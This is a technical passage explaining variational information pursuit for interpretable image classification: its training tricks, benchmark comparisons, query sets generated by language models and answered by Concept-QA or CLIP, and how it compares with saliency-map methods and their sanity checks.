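An ordinary network takes an input of fixed size, but histories vary in length, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues used masking. For the birds, the history is a list of 312 numbers, with 1 for yes, −1 for no and 0 for a question the program hasn't asked. For patches, it is the picture with the unrevealed pixels set to zero. They also tried networks that take a set of question-answer pairs as input, but on the birds these needed more questions to reach the same accuracy.

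The querier outputs a score for each question, and the program asks the question with the highest score. This choice is a problem for training, which measures how a tiny change in each weight would change the loss. If the two best scores are 2.0 and 1.9, a tiny change in either doesn't change which question is asked, so the measured effect is zero and the querier would never improve.

The remedy is the *straight-through* gradient. The program makes the hard choice and computes the loss from it, but computes the gradient as if it had used a softmax, a smooth version of the choice that gives question i a share proportional to exp(scoreᵢ/τ). Lowering the temperature τ shifts the shares toward the highest score. With scores of 2.0, 1.9 and 0, the shares are 49%, 44% and 7% at τ = 1, and 62%, 38% and almost nothing at τ = 0.2. Training starts at τ = 1 and lowers it steadily to 0.2. The gradient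 is biased because the loss was computed from the hard choice, not the softmax, but it still indicates which of the querier's scores to raise.

The remaining choice is which histories to train on. Ideally, training would use only the histories that arise in information pursuit, but finding those requires the querier that training is meant to produce. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call this a "chicken-and-egg" dilemma and approach it in two stages. In the first stage, the program picks a random number between 0 and |Q|, then draws that many questions at random. This covers every possible history, but inefficiently. With 312 questions, only about one random history in 15 has 20 answers or fewer, and even those contain arbitrary questions that a good querier would never ask.

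In the second stage, the program again draws a random length, but it builds the history by running the current querier for that many questions. The empty history can always come up, so the querier should eventually learn the best first question, then the best second question after each answer, and so on. On most of the datasets tested, adding this second stage improved the trade-off between accuracy and the number of questions. Skipping the random stage and using only the second often gave slightly better results than using both. But building each history with the querier requires running it many times, so the random stage achieves most of the performance with much less computation.

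### What the proof leaves open

The derivation describes the best possible pair of functions, assuming each history can have its own question and its own posterior. It covers only histories that have a positive probability of appearing in training. A real network uses one set of weights for all histories, so improving the choice of question after one history may worsen it after another. The 312 bird questions allow up to 10¹⁴⁹ histories, since each question can be unasked, answered yes or answered no. Training also uses a limited number of images and a biased gradient, and it may stop well short of the optimum.

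The predictor's error can also distort the querier's choice. Suppose the predictor has wrongly learned that a striped animal without visible hooves is a tiger with probability 0.9999, when the correct figure is 5/6. This error adds about 0.94 bits to the loss for "hooves?", bringing it to 1.33 bits. The useless question about the legs now has the lower loss, at 1 bit, so the querier would learn to choose it. Further training should correct an error this large. Smaller errors can persist, and they matter most when two questions have nearly equal gains.

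It is hard to tell how often this happens on real photographs, because nobody knows the true gains to check the querier's choices against. The predictor was as accurate with all 312 bird answers as a network trained only to classify from complete answers, which is somewhat reassuring. But this is little evidence of how well it predicts from the short histories used to choose the early questions.

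A querier that picks second-best questions makes the chain longer than necessary, but the prediction still depends only on the answers in the chain. An error in the predictor makes the posterior wrong, and because the posterior determines when to stop, the chain may also end too early. In G-IP, Bayes' rule links each posterior to the previous one, whereas V-IP's predictor computes each posterior afresh from the masked list, and nothing in its design forces successive posteriors to be consistent.

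### Speed and chain quality in the 2023 experiments

On the same server, G-IP took about 47 seconds to choose one patch of an MNIST digit, and V-IP took 0.11 seconds. At 5.2 patches per digit, G-IP would take about 28 days to go through the 10,000 test images one at a time, which agrees with the "few weeks" that Chattopadhyay and colleagues report. They claim a smaller speed-up of 10 to 100 times across all their tasks. V-IP has to train its networks first, but after that each question takes one run of the querier.

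The quality of the chains was compared by varying the stopping threshold and plotting accuracy against the average number of questions. The area under this curve, rescaled to account for the size of the query set, is larger when a method reaches high accuracy with few questions.

| | Random questions | RAM | RAM+ | G-IP | V-IP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.557 | 0.662 | 0.695 | 0.736 | 0.716 |
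| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.868 | 0.916 | 0.920 | 0.964 | 0.956 |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 0.775 | 0.832 | 0.841 | 0.872 | 0.911 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.735 | 0.770 | 0.804 | 0.831 | 0.849 |

V-IP scores slightly lower than G-IP on birds and digits and higher on the other two. These differences are somewhat uncertain because G-IP was so slow that Chattopadhyay and colleagues ran it only once, so we don't know how much its scores vary from run to run. The V-IP figures are averages over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.008 for the birds. Both methods score well above random questions.

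RAM and RAM+ use reinforcement learning, which means they learn by trial and error to choose questions that bring a high reward. RAM receives its reward only at the end of the chain, based on how well the classifier then predicts the class, while RAM+ receives one after every question. For a fair comparison, both used networks of the same design as V-IP's. RAM+ beat RAM on all four datasets. This fits Chattopadhyay and colleagues' tentative explanation for V-IP's advantage, which is that a reward at the end of a long chain gives little indication of which questions earned it, whereas V-IP's loss for each question is based on the next prediction. Reinforcement learning did worst on news headlines, where the program had 1,000 possible questions. RAM scored 0.389 there, below the 0.423 for random questions, while V-IP scored 0.680 in the main results and 0.664 in the appendix.

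A generative model may still be the better choice when data are scarce, because its assumptions about how answers arise, if roughly right, make up for the missing data. In a diagnosis task with 66 symptoms, four diseases and the answers yes, no and can't say, 528 probabilities would determine the best question after every history if the answers were independent given the disease. A querier trained without that assumption has to generalise from its examples to more than 10³⁹ possible histories.

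Chattopadhyay and colleagues conjectured that generative methods have an advantage on small datasets, and they cite results on two medical datasets with about 500 training cases each. On MuZhi, which has 66 symptoms, the generative method BSODA diagnosed 72.6% of cases correctly after 20 questions, against 70.6% for V-IP. On the other dataset, BSODA scored 81.1% and V-IP 80.6%, a gap well within V-IP's standard deviation of 1.9 points. The 2-point gap on MuZhi is nearly twice the standard deviation of 1.1, but a reinforcement-learning method also beat V-IP there, which the conjecture doesn't explain. On a synthetic dataset with 200 diseases, V-IP scored 68.1% and BSODA 55.6%. The evidence for an advantage on small data is therefore weak, although the reasoning behind it is sound.

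Later medical work has favoured the variational approach. *IP-CRR* (2025) trains a querier and a predictor with V-IP's objective to classify written reports on chest X-rays. *Uncertainty-Aware Information Pursuit for Interpretable and Reliable Medical Image Analysis* (2025) says the original framework is difficult to scale because it relies on deep generative models.

### The same problem in feature selection

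Researchers at the University of Washington arrived at nearly the same method while trying to save money on measurements. A hospital deciding which test to run next on an emergency patient faces the same choice as the bird program, with test results as the answers. In *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection*, Covert, Qiu and colleagues (2023) also train one network to select the next measurement and another to predict the outcome, and they score the pair by the prediction loss after that measurement.

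They first prove that the loss-minimising predictor is the true posterior, whichever measurement the first network selects. They then prove that, given this predictor, the loss-minimising selection is the measurement with the largest conditional mutual information. If two measurements tie for the largest value, the optimal selector may divide its probability between them. The proof requires conditions similar to those of V-IP: training must cover every subset of measurements, and both networks must be flexible enough to represent the optimum. The argument also extends to predicting a number instead of a class. With squared error as the loss, the optimal selector chooses the measurement expected to leave the least variance in that number.

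The main practical difference between the two methods is how they handle the hard choice. V-IP makes the choice and then substitutes a smooth gradient. Covert and colleagues soften the choice itself during training, so the predictor receives a blend of several measurements, mostly the preferred one. The gradient is therefore correct for the calculation performed, but the predictor trains on blends it never receives in use.

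They also describe how to estimate a gain from predictions alone. One samples possible answers to a question given the history, computes the posterior after each, and averages the divergences of these posteriors from their mean. If the answer makes no difference to the prediction, the posteriors coincide and the estimate is zero. The estimate approaches the true gain as the number of samples grows, but only if both the posteriors and the sampled answers come from the true distributions, and producing realistic answers again requires a generative model. *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* notes a similar difficulty for language models, where one would have to collect samples and estimate the remaining entropy separately for every candidate question.

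The scores of a querier that only picks the best question aren't information gains, so the program can't tell whether that question is worth 0.5 bits or 0.001. It therefore can't stop when the gain becomes too small, or prefer a cheap test to an expensive one that is only slightly more informative. Gadgil, Covert and Lee (2023), in *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection*, return to estimating the gain itself, but without a generative model. The derivation above suggests how this can work. If the predictor is accurate, the expected fall in its loss from one more answer equals the information gain, and a network can learn to predict that fall from ordinary labelled data. Their method allows the number of measurements to vary between cases and the measurements to differ in cost, and they report consistent improvements over recent methods on a variety of datasets.

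### Replacing the gain with a geometric calculation

All the methods so far require training before they can rank questions. *Information Maximization Perspective of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit with Applications to Explainable AI* (Chattopadhyay, Pilgrim and Vidal, 2023) showed that in one special setting, ranking the questions only requires measuring angles between vectors.

Orthogonal matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing, approximates a vector x by a weighted sum of a few vectors, called atoms, from a fixed collection. It starts with the atom most strongly correlated with x, fits its weight, and subtracts the weighted atom from x to get the residual. It then picks the atom most correlated with the residual, refits all the weights, and continues until the residual is small. Like information pursuit, it chooses greedily and discounts what earlier choices have already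 covered.

The difficulty in making this exact is that information gain applies to random quantities, and here x is a fixed vector. Chattopadhyay and colleagues got around it by introducing a random Gaussian vector Z. The unknown to be predicted is the dot product of x with Z, and the answer to each "question" is the dot product of an atom with Z. Two Gaussian quantities with correlation ρ share −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits of information, so the most informative atom is the one with the largest correlation, positive or negative. In this setting, the correlation is the cosine of the angle between the atom and x. After the first choice, the same holds for the parts that the selected atoms don't already cover:

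next atom = the one that maximises |⟨d⊥, x⊥⟩| / (‖d⊥‖ ‖x⊥‖)

Here d⊥ and x⊥ are the parts of the atom d and of x that the selected atoms can't express, so x⊥ is the residual. This rule selects the atom that reduces the residual most, and was already known as orthogonal least squares. Ordinary orthogonal matching pursuit uses the same numerator but doesn't divide by the length of d⊥. In simulations with random atoms, the two methods recovered the correct combination almost equally often.

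To apply this to images, they used CLIP, a model that converts both pictures and phrases into vectors, so that a picture and a phrase that describes it point in similar directions. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Convert each phrase in a list of concepts into a vector. These vectors are the atoms.
2. Convert the image into a vector x.
3. Run the selection rule for a fixed number of steps, which gives a short list of concepts with a weight for each.
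4. Predict the class from these weights with a linear classifier trained for the purpose.

For a photograph of a tiger, the nine selected concepts included "black and white striped fur" and "prey animal" with positive weights and "salty flavor" and "witch" with negative ones. "A Savannah" also received a positive weight, although the picture didn't show one. Chattopadhyay and colleagues suspect that CLIP associates tigers with that habitat.

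The geometric rule itself needs no training. Selecting ten concepts for each of the 1.28 million training images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, took about 6 hours on one graphics processor, and selecting 50 took about 40 hours. Training V-IP on the same images took about four days. When both methods used the same concepts, the geometric rule offered a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of concepts on three of the five datasets. The two performed about equally on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and V-IP did better on the bird dataset.

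To gain this speed, the method targets the image's vector instead of its class, so it favours concepts that describe the picture well, whether or not they distinguish one class from another. For example, "feathers" may describe a bird very well but be useless for identifying its species, which may partly explain the weaker result on that dataset. Chattopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that the selection ignores the class and that this is why they need a separate classifier.

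The rule also uses the whole image vector to select every concept, including the first, whereas information pursuit chooses each question using only the answers so far. This helps to explain why the first few concepts were more predictive than V-IP's first few questions, but it also means that a reader can't tell from the earlier entries why the next one came up.

*Enhancing Performance of Explainable AI Models with Constrained Concept Refinement* (2025) starts from information pursuit's usual formulation, with vectors representing the questions, and proves that the greedy choice has a closed-form solution under certain assumptions. The program can then find the next question with a linear projection instead of estimating mutual information.

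## Where the questions and their answers come from

All the methods described so far take the list of questions as given and treat the answers as correct. A querier can find the best question on its list but can't add new ones, and a predictor can't detect false answers. The query set and the answering model, the system that answers the questions from the image, therefore limit the quality of a query-answer chain.

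Chattopadhyay and colleagues call a query set sufficient if any two images with the same answers to every query also have the same class probabilities. Questions about colour alone aren't sufficient for telling crows from ravens, because both birds are black all over, but adding a question about tail shape might make the set sufficient. The definition only requires that the answers reliably separate the classes, so a set can satisfy it even if the queries mean nothing to people or the answers are false. Establishing that people understand the queries and that the answers are true takes a separate check.

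### Image patches

The simplest query set needs no words, because the answer to each query is a patch of pixels instead of a yes or no. Chattopadhyay and colleagues' comparison of single pixels with 4 × 4 patches was part of a test with four patch sizes on black-and-white versions of the MNIST digits. The table gives the averages at 99% confidence:

| Patch size | Average number of queries | Pixels revealed | Share of the picture |
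|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 21.1 | 21.1 | 2.7% |
| 2 × 2 | 9.6 | 32.8 | 4.2% |
| 3 × 3 | 5.2 | 44.7 | 5.7% |
| 4 × 4 | 4.6 | 54.7 | 6.9% |

Larger patches shorten the chain because each answer can carry more information. Identifying one of ten equally likely digits takes 3.32 bits. A black or white pixel supplies at most one bit, while a patch of nine pixels can supply up to nine. The savings soon shrink as patches grow, from 11.5 queries when going from 1 × 1 to 2 × 2 to only 0.6 when going from 3 × 3 to 4 × 4. The largest patches also overlap more. Without overlap, 4.6 patches of 16 pixels would reveal about 74 pixels, but roughly a quarter of what they showed was already known.

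Chattopadhyay and colleagues chose 3 × 3 patches because a patch that size usually shows one edge or stroke, whereas a single pixel has no shape and a 4 × 4 patch may contain several features.

With patches, the answers can't be wrong, because the program copies them straight from the picture, but the reader has to work out what they mean. In a run on the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST, the program found black pixels at the bottom centre of a picture, and the probability of trousers jumped to nearly 100%. A person can see that the black patch is the gap between the legs, but the chain contains only a position and nine black pixels.

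The queries also limit what the program can distinguish. With all the black-and-white patches available, a neural network classified 88.4% of the clothing pictures correctly, while the best published result on the original greyscale versions was 96.7%. Chattopadhyay and colleagues attribute the difference to the loss of grey tones, which makes shirts and pullovers hard to tell apart.

### Attributes that people labelled

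The bird dataset has about 3.7 million labels for its 312 attributes, and many are unreliable. In 2022 Chattopadhyay and colleagues cleaned the labels by majority vote within each species, then used them to train a convolutional network, a common type of neural network for images. This network answers the queries for new photographs, which have no labels. The group cleaned the labels the same way when it later tested the limits on chain length.

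The vote removes careless answers, but it also changes what a query means. "Does the bird have a yellow belly?" becomes "Does the bird belong to a species that people usually label as yellow-bellied?" If a bird of such a species is photographed from behind, the cleaned label is still "yes." The network can only learn to give that answer from other parts of the picture, such as the head or the back, so its answer may partly be a guess at the species. Someone who checks the chain against the photograph won't be able to see the yellow belly.

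Hand-labelling is also hard to extend to larger datasets. One list used for ImageNet contains 4,523 queries, so fully labelling the training images would require about 5.8 billion answers.

### Concepts written by a language model

In *Bootstrapping Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Vision Models* (Chattopadhyay, Chan and Vidal, 2024), an existing language model writes the queries, and a small network called Concept-QA answers them.

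The queries came from lists that Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues had obtained from OpenAI's language model GPT-3. They had prompted it for three things about each class: the most important features for recognising it, the things people most often see around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. Filters then removed phrases of more than 30 characters and phrases too similar to a class name. Without the second filter, a query could be whether a picture of a zebra contains a zebra, and the answer would identify the class without explaining anything. Each remaining phrase became a query of the form "Is this concept present in the image?"

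The resulting lists range from 128 queries for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, to 4,523 for ImageNet. Nobody checked each phrase against actual pictures, and some describe things a still photograph can't show, such as "fast, erratic flight patterns" in the list for birds.

Researchers still build lists in much the same way. The procedure in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the same 30-character limit and also removes phrases that resemble a class name. In five runs for CIFAR-100, the language model proposed an average of 26 concepts per class, of which about 17 passed the filters. *IP-CRR*, the system for chest X-ray reports, instead draws its queries from a large collection of existing reports, so the list reflects what radiologists write about.

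### Why similarity scores make a chain unreadable

CLIP compares its vectors for a picture and a phrase to score how well the two match. This makes it seem well suited to answering such queries, but they need a yes or no, and the score is a number. For a photograph of a bison and the concept "mammal", the score is about 0.24, and a reader cannot tell from it whether the picture shows a mammal.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues turn this complaint into a test. A history is interpretable if a person shown any picture can tell whether it fits the history. After "mammal: yes", a person can do this easily, because the pictures that fit are exactly the pictures of mammals. In one run on ImageNet with CLIP's scores, the first query was about an ingredients label and the answer was −1.35, after rescaling to an average of zero. Nobody can look at a picture and say whether it would also get −1.35, so the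 reader doesn't know which pictures still fit the history and can't judge why the next query is about dorsal fins.

The program can still use these scores to predict the class. In a run on a photograph of a shark, eight queries narrowed the possibilities to great white and tiger sharks. The program then asked about a mahout (a person who drives an elephant) and a shaggy mane, and the two scores helped to raise its confidence in a great white shark above 80%. Pictures of the two species can get different mahout scores even though neither contains a mahout, so the score can help to tell them apart. Such a chain satisfies the definition of sufficiency but gives a person no reason for the prediction.

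The easiest fix is to treat every score above the average as a yes and every other score as a no. This makes the chain readable, but many of the answers are false.

### How Concept-QA learns to answer

Concept-QA needs labelled examples to learn from, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues generate the labels by combining two models. They ask GPT whether a concept is salient for recognising a class, with yes, no or depends as the possible replies. If GPT replies no, every training image of that class gets the label no. Otherwise, CLIP's score for the individual image decides. For an image x of class y and a concept C, the label is

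P(C = 1 | x, y) = P_GPT(C = 1 | y) × P_CLIP(C = 1 | x)

P_GPT is 0 if GPT replied no and 1 otherwise. P_CLIP rescales CLIP's scores for the image so that they run from 0 to 1:

P_CLIP(C = 1 | x) = (s_C − s_min) / (s_max − s_min)

Here s_C is the score of concept C, and s_min and s_max are the lowest and highest scores that any concept on the list gets for this image.

In an invented example, the scores for a photograph of a tiger range from 0.14 to 0.30. The concept "white" scores 0.22. GPT's answer for it is "depends", because some tigers are white, so the label is (0.22 − 0.14) / (0.30 − 0.14) = 0.5. "A garment" scores 0.26, which would give a label of 0.75 using CLIP alone, but GPT classes garments as irrelevant to recognising tigers, so the label is 0.

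The method is practical because GPT judges classes instead of images. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 4,523 concepts, GPT makes about 4.5 million judgements, while CLIP, which takes little compute to run, produces the billions of scores for individual images. Concept-QA then learns to reproduce the labels from CLIP's vectors for the image and the concept. It never receives the class, so it can also answer questions about new images. It answers yes if its estimated probability exceeds a threshold of 0.4 or 0.5, depending on the dataset.

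The labels have weaknesses that training can't remove. GPT's answers indicate whether a concept helps to recognise the class, which is different from whether it appears in the picture. If GPT's answer is that grass is irrelevant to tigers, every picture of a tiger lying on grass gets the label "grass: no". For every image, the rescaling also gives one concept a CLIP probability of 1, even if nothing on the list is visible. Chattopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that the labels rely on the class being the focus of the picture, which limits the method to image classification.

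### How often the answers are right

No true answers existed for these lists of concepts, so the researchers created some by looking at pairs of an image and a concept and marking whether the concept was present. The main text reports about 2,500 pairs per dataset, while the appendix reports 2,000. Labeling 500 pairs took about 20 minutes, or 2.4 seconds per pair.

The table compares Concept-QA with thresholded CLIP scores and with two versions of BLIP-2, a vision-language model that answers questions about pictures. It gives accuracy followed by the F1 score. Places365 is a collection of photographs of scenes such as kitchens and beaches.

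| | Concept-QA | CLIP with a threshold | BLIP-2 FlanT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.87 / 0.56 | 0.55 / 0.39 | 0.86 / 0.56 |
| Places365 | 0.83 / 0.45 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.87 / 0.62 |
| Birds | 0.80 / 0.54 | 0.56 / 0.48 | 0.70 / 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.80 / 0.62 | 0.58 / 0.47 | 0.83 / 0.59 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.80 / 0.38 | 0.51 / 0.21 | 0.87 / 0.41 |

Accuracy makes the answers look better than they are, because most concepts on a list are absent from any given picture. If 90 of 100 true answers are no, a program that always says no has an accuracy of 90% and never detects anything. The F1 score ignores correct noes:

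F1 = 2 × correct yeses / (2 × correct yeses + wrong answers)

The program that always answers no gets an F1 score of 0. The other version of BLIP-2, built on a language model called OPT, came close to this on CIFAR-100, with an accuracy of 0.86 and an F1 score of 0.07.

The two scores together give a rough breakdown of Concept-QA's answers on ImageNet. Out of 100 pairs, 13 answers were wrong. An F1 score of 0.56 then implies about 8 correct yeses, which leaves about 79 correct noes. Concept-QA, the researchers or both said yes to about 21 pairs, but they agreed on only about 8 of these.

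The way the researchers chose the pairs makes this more worrying. According to the appendix, they drew equal numbers of yes and no answers from each system, yet the scores imply that the concept was present in at most about 22% of the ImageNet pairs. More than half of the sampled yes answers must therefore have been wrong. The systems include the two versions based on CLIP's scores, which probably gave the most false yeses. Even so, false yeses matter a great deal to a chain, because a yes to a rare concept usually changes the posterior far more than another no.

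Concept-QA beat the thresholded CLIP scores on both measures on all five datasets. BLIP-2 FlanT5 beat Concept-QA on Places365, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues suspect that CLIP's image vectors miss important features of scenes. A simple classifier trained on those vectors classified only 55% of the scenes correctly. BLIP-2 did worse than Concept-QA on birds, probably because a general-purpose model has too little information about their plumage. GPT-3.5 had the same difficulty, so the researchers replaced it with GPT-4 for the bird labels.

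Better answers also led to shorter chains. V-IP generally needed fewer questions to reach a given accuracy with Concept-QA than with CLIP. It also did better with Concept-QA than with BLIP-2 on CIFAR-10 and, by a wide margin, on birds. On CIFAR-100, where BLIP-2's answers were slightly more reliable, BLIP-2 overtook Concept-QA once the chains were long enough. Concept-QA still gives wrong answers, and one of them led V-IP to ask questions about snakes when the image showed a shark.

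The researchers decided against using the largest model available because it was too slow. BLIP-2 took 1.52 seconds per answer and Concept-QA took 0.04, so a chain of 50 answers would take 76 seconds with BLIP-2 and 2 seconds with Concept-QA. Training requires far more answers than a single chain. One pass through ImageNet would have taken about 4,128 hours on a graphics processor with BLIP-2, compared with half an hour with Concept-QA.

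### Learning the questions from data

A language model writes a query set without information about how well the answering model can answer each query, or which queries will separate the classes in a particular dataset. In *Learning Interpretable Queries for Explainable Image Classification with Information Pursuit*, Kolek, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2023) use training to improve the query set.

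They first collected about 300,000 short phrases. Some came from lists that a language model had written for particular datasets. Others came from a second language model, which read captions of photographs and suggested up to 20 visual concepts for each. CLIP turned every phrase into a vector. The query set itself consists of fewer than 1,000 adjustable vectors θ₁, …, θ_K in the same space, and each of them stands for the nearest phrase:

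query i = the phrase u that minimises ‖θᵢ − u‖²

Training moves the adjustable vectors to lower V-IP's loss. When a vector comes closer to a different phrase, the query changes to that phrase. In one run, "driver" became "driver on the road" and finally "van on the road". In another, "photo-shop edits" ended up as "grey feathers". Replacing each vector with its nearest phrase keeps every query readable, but it also blocks the gradient, because a tiny movement usually leaves the nearest phrase unchanged. Training gets around this with the same straight-through method that V-IP uses for the querier's choice.

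The querier identifies queries by their number, so changing the list during training can undo some of what it has learned. Suppose it has learned to ask query 17 after a yes to "animal". If query 17 then changes from "wings" to "steering wheel", asking it at that point is no longer useful. Kolek and colleagues therefore alternate between updating the querier and the predictor four times with the list frozen and updating the list once with both networks frozen.

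The table compares this with training everything jointly. RIVAL-10 has ten classes of everyday objects and animals, ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and Stanford Cars contains photographs of car models. The last column shows results for a version with alternating training that uses CLIP's scores as answers instead of yes and no.

| | Number of questions | Alternating | Joint | Scores as answers |
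|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIVAL-10 | 10 | 98.73% | 98.26% | 99.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95.12% | 87.00% | 96.92% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 75.20% | 75.67% | 82.45% |
| ImageNet-100 | 50 | 83.99% | 83.88% | 87.73% |
| Birds | 100 | 74.52% | 72.14% | 81.65% |
| Stanford Cars | 100 | 82.39% | 79.18% | 87.20% |

Alternation was much more accurate than joint training on CIFAR-10, and two to three points more accurate on birds and cars. It made almost no difference on ImageNet-100, and joint training was slightly ahead on CIFAR-100. The learned lists gave higher accuracy than lists straight from a language model on all six datasets. The starting list mattered little, since lists from a language model, random phrases and phrases spread evenly by a clustering algorithm all ended within five points of one another.

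However, the higher accuracy doesn't show that the answers are true. Kolek and colleagues rescale CLIP's scores for each image to run from 0 to 1, as in the formula for Concept-QA's labels, and count any score above 0.5 as a yes. Chattopadhyay and colleagues had already tested this rule on ImageNet, where it had an accuracy of 0.50 and an F1 score of 0.27, worse than the thresholded scores in the earlier table. Kolek and colleagues use a larger version of CLIP and other queries, so their answers may be better than that.

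The rule also makes each answer depend on the rest of the list. Suppose the lowest score for an image is 0.15, the highest is 0.25 and "stripes" scores 0.21. The rescaled score is 0.6, so the answer is yes. If training then adds a phrase that scores 0.30, the rescaled score for "stripes" falls to 0.4 and the answer for the same image becomes no.

Training rewards a query when its answers help predict the class, whether or not they are true. In a chain for a photograph of a jellyfish, the program got a yes to "spaghetti-like strands", which describes the tentacles well, a yes to "UFO", presumably because of the animal's shape, and a false yes to "anemone". Kolek and colleagues treat the anemone answer as an error by CLIP and call for more reliable answering models. Such errors may also help keep a query on the list, since a false yes is useful for prediction if CLIP gives it consistently to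 jellyfish and rarely to other animals.

### Answering models since 2023

BLIP-2 and GPT-3.5 are old models, so the scores above don't indicate how well a current model would answer. Researchers now trust newer models with this kind of work. *VIGOR* (2026), a benchmark for the visual reasons that AI models give, has a vocabulary of 3,011 concepts. Three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google filtered the candidate concepts, keeping those that received at least two votes. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then checked each image for visible concepts missing from the existing labels.

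Labelling a large dataset in full is still expensive. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), a model labels images in grids of 25, marking which ones contain a given concept. Even with this saving, the researchers couldn't afford to label the whole dataset, so they labelled at most 1,000 images per concept.

Answers from a language model can also make predictions worse. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes an artificial task about robots for testing concept bottleneck models, which score named concepts and then predict the class from the scores. In one setting, such a model was right 84.5% of the time without corrections. Its accuracy rose to 91.8% when a perfect source corrected at most one uncertain concept per robot, but fell to 83.9% when a language model supplied the corrections instead.

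One way to check a doubtful answer is to ask again. *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) studies language models that question a vision-language model over several rounds and sometimes rephrase an earlier question to see whether the answer changes. Information pursuit wouldn't repeat a query in the same words, because if the answering model always gives the same answer to the same query, the information gain is zero. A rephrased query can have a positive gain, but information pursuit can ask it only if the query set contains it.

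Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggested labelling a small part of the data by hand and combining these labels with the automatic ones. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) do something similar for concept bottleneck models in *Concepts Worth Having*. Experts label the concepts in a few images, and a vision-language model converts all the images to vectors. For each concept, a Gaussian process then uses the experts' labels to predict labels for the other images. This statistical method predicts a value for a new point from known values nearby and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. An image whose vector is close to those of images that experts labelled "red" therefore gets a high probability of "red".

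The method uses the vision-language model only to measure which images are similar, not to decide whether a concept is present. Debole and colleagues argue that the overall arrangement of the images by similarity is more reliable than the model's individual answers. They report more accurate concepts than methods that rely on a vision-language model alone, even when experts label as little as 1% of the data, which would be about 118 photographs in a dataset the size of the bird collection. The method's uncertainty estimates also help decide which concepts the experts should label next, and in a query-answer chain they could show which answers a reader should check.

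## The case for saliency maps and how they compare

A saliency map needs only a picture and an existing classifier, without a query set or an answering model. The main methods differ in how they measure what each pixel contributed to the classifier's output for one class.

### How the main methods score pixels

The simplest method uses the gradient. Let x be the picture as a list of pixel values, and let S(x) be the network's score for a class before it converts the scores to probabilities. Pixel j then gets the value

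∂S(x) / ∂xⱼ

which measures how fast the class score would change if someone changed that pixel slightly. One backward pass through the network yields the values for all pixels at once.

A gradient can be zero even for pixels that matter a lot. For example, a classifier of two-pixel images could compute its class score as x₁ + x₂, capped at 1. If both pixels are fully bright, at 1, darkening either one alone leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are zero. But the score would fall to 0 if both pixels were fully dark.

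*Integrated Gradients* gets around this problem, known as saturation. It starts from a baseline picture x̄, usually an all-black one, and adds up the gradients while the baseline gradually turns into the actual picture:

IGⱼ(x) = (xⱼ − x̄ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) / ∂xⱼ dα

In the example, the two pixels brighten together. Each has a gradient of 1 until they reach half brightness and 0 after that, so each scores 0.5.

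Supporters value Integrated Gradients for the axioms it satisfies. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) defines two of them. *Completeness* requires the pixel scores to add up to S(x) − S(x̄), the difference between the outputs for the picture and for the baseline. In the example, 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 − 0. *Linearity* requires that if a model adds up a separate function of each pixel, each pixel gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

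*SHAP* also satisfies both axioms. It uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's winnings among its players. SHAP starts with all pixels hidden and reveals them one at a time in a random order. A pixel's score is the change in S when it appears, averaged over all orders. In the example, whichever pixel comes first raises S from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each again gets 0.5. An exact calculation is infeasible for pictures, because even a 28 × 28 digit has about 10²³⁶ possible sets of revealed pixels. Programs therefore approximate the scores, for instance by hiding whole groups of pixels. DeepSHAP is a faster approximation designed for neural networks.

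*Grad-CAM* works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. That layer outputs a set of feature maps A¹, A², …, each a coarse grid of numbers showing where in the picture some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of S over each grid to get a weight wₖ, then computes

map = max(0, Σ wₖ Aᵏ)

The result highlights the places where patterns that raise the class score occur. It is coarser than a map of individual pixels.

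### What saliency maps offer

Hospitals and companies already use classifiers that nobody designed to be interpretable. Saliency maps are post hoc, so they work on these classifiers as they are. Information pursuit can only replace such a classifier, which may reduce accuracy. In 2022, Chattopadhyay and colleagues reported 76.7% accuracy for information pursuit on the bird photographs and cited 82.7% for the best black-box model.

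A saliency map can also point to evidence that nobody thought to write a query for. Suppose a classifier relies on a hospital's watermark in the corner of its X-rays. A query set about lungs and ribs contains no question about watermarks, but a saliency map covers the whole image, including that corner.

Saliency maps show where in the image the evidence lies, which a yes-or-no answer does not. A doctor who learns that a brain region is dilated still has to find it, while a heat map marks the place to check. Maps could also help with query-answer chains, because the model that answers the queries is usually also a black box. If it answers yes to "yellow belly?" for a bird photographed from behind, a map for that answer might show that the model relied on the bird's head.

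### The randomisation tests

These advantages matter only if the scores depend on what the classifier has learned. An edge detector uses no classifier and only marks sharp changes in brightness, yet its outlines look much like some saliency maps. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore tested whether the maps change when the classifier is ruined.

In their first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and continuing until no learned weights were left. For Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, this took 17 stages. After each stage they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals. A map that stays the same can't help find faults in the model, because a model with random weights would produce it too.

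In the second test, they shuffled the training pictures' labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new pictures. If its maps resemble those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps don't explain how pictures relate to classes.

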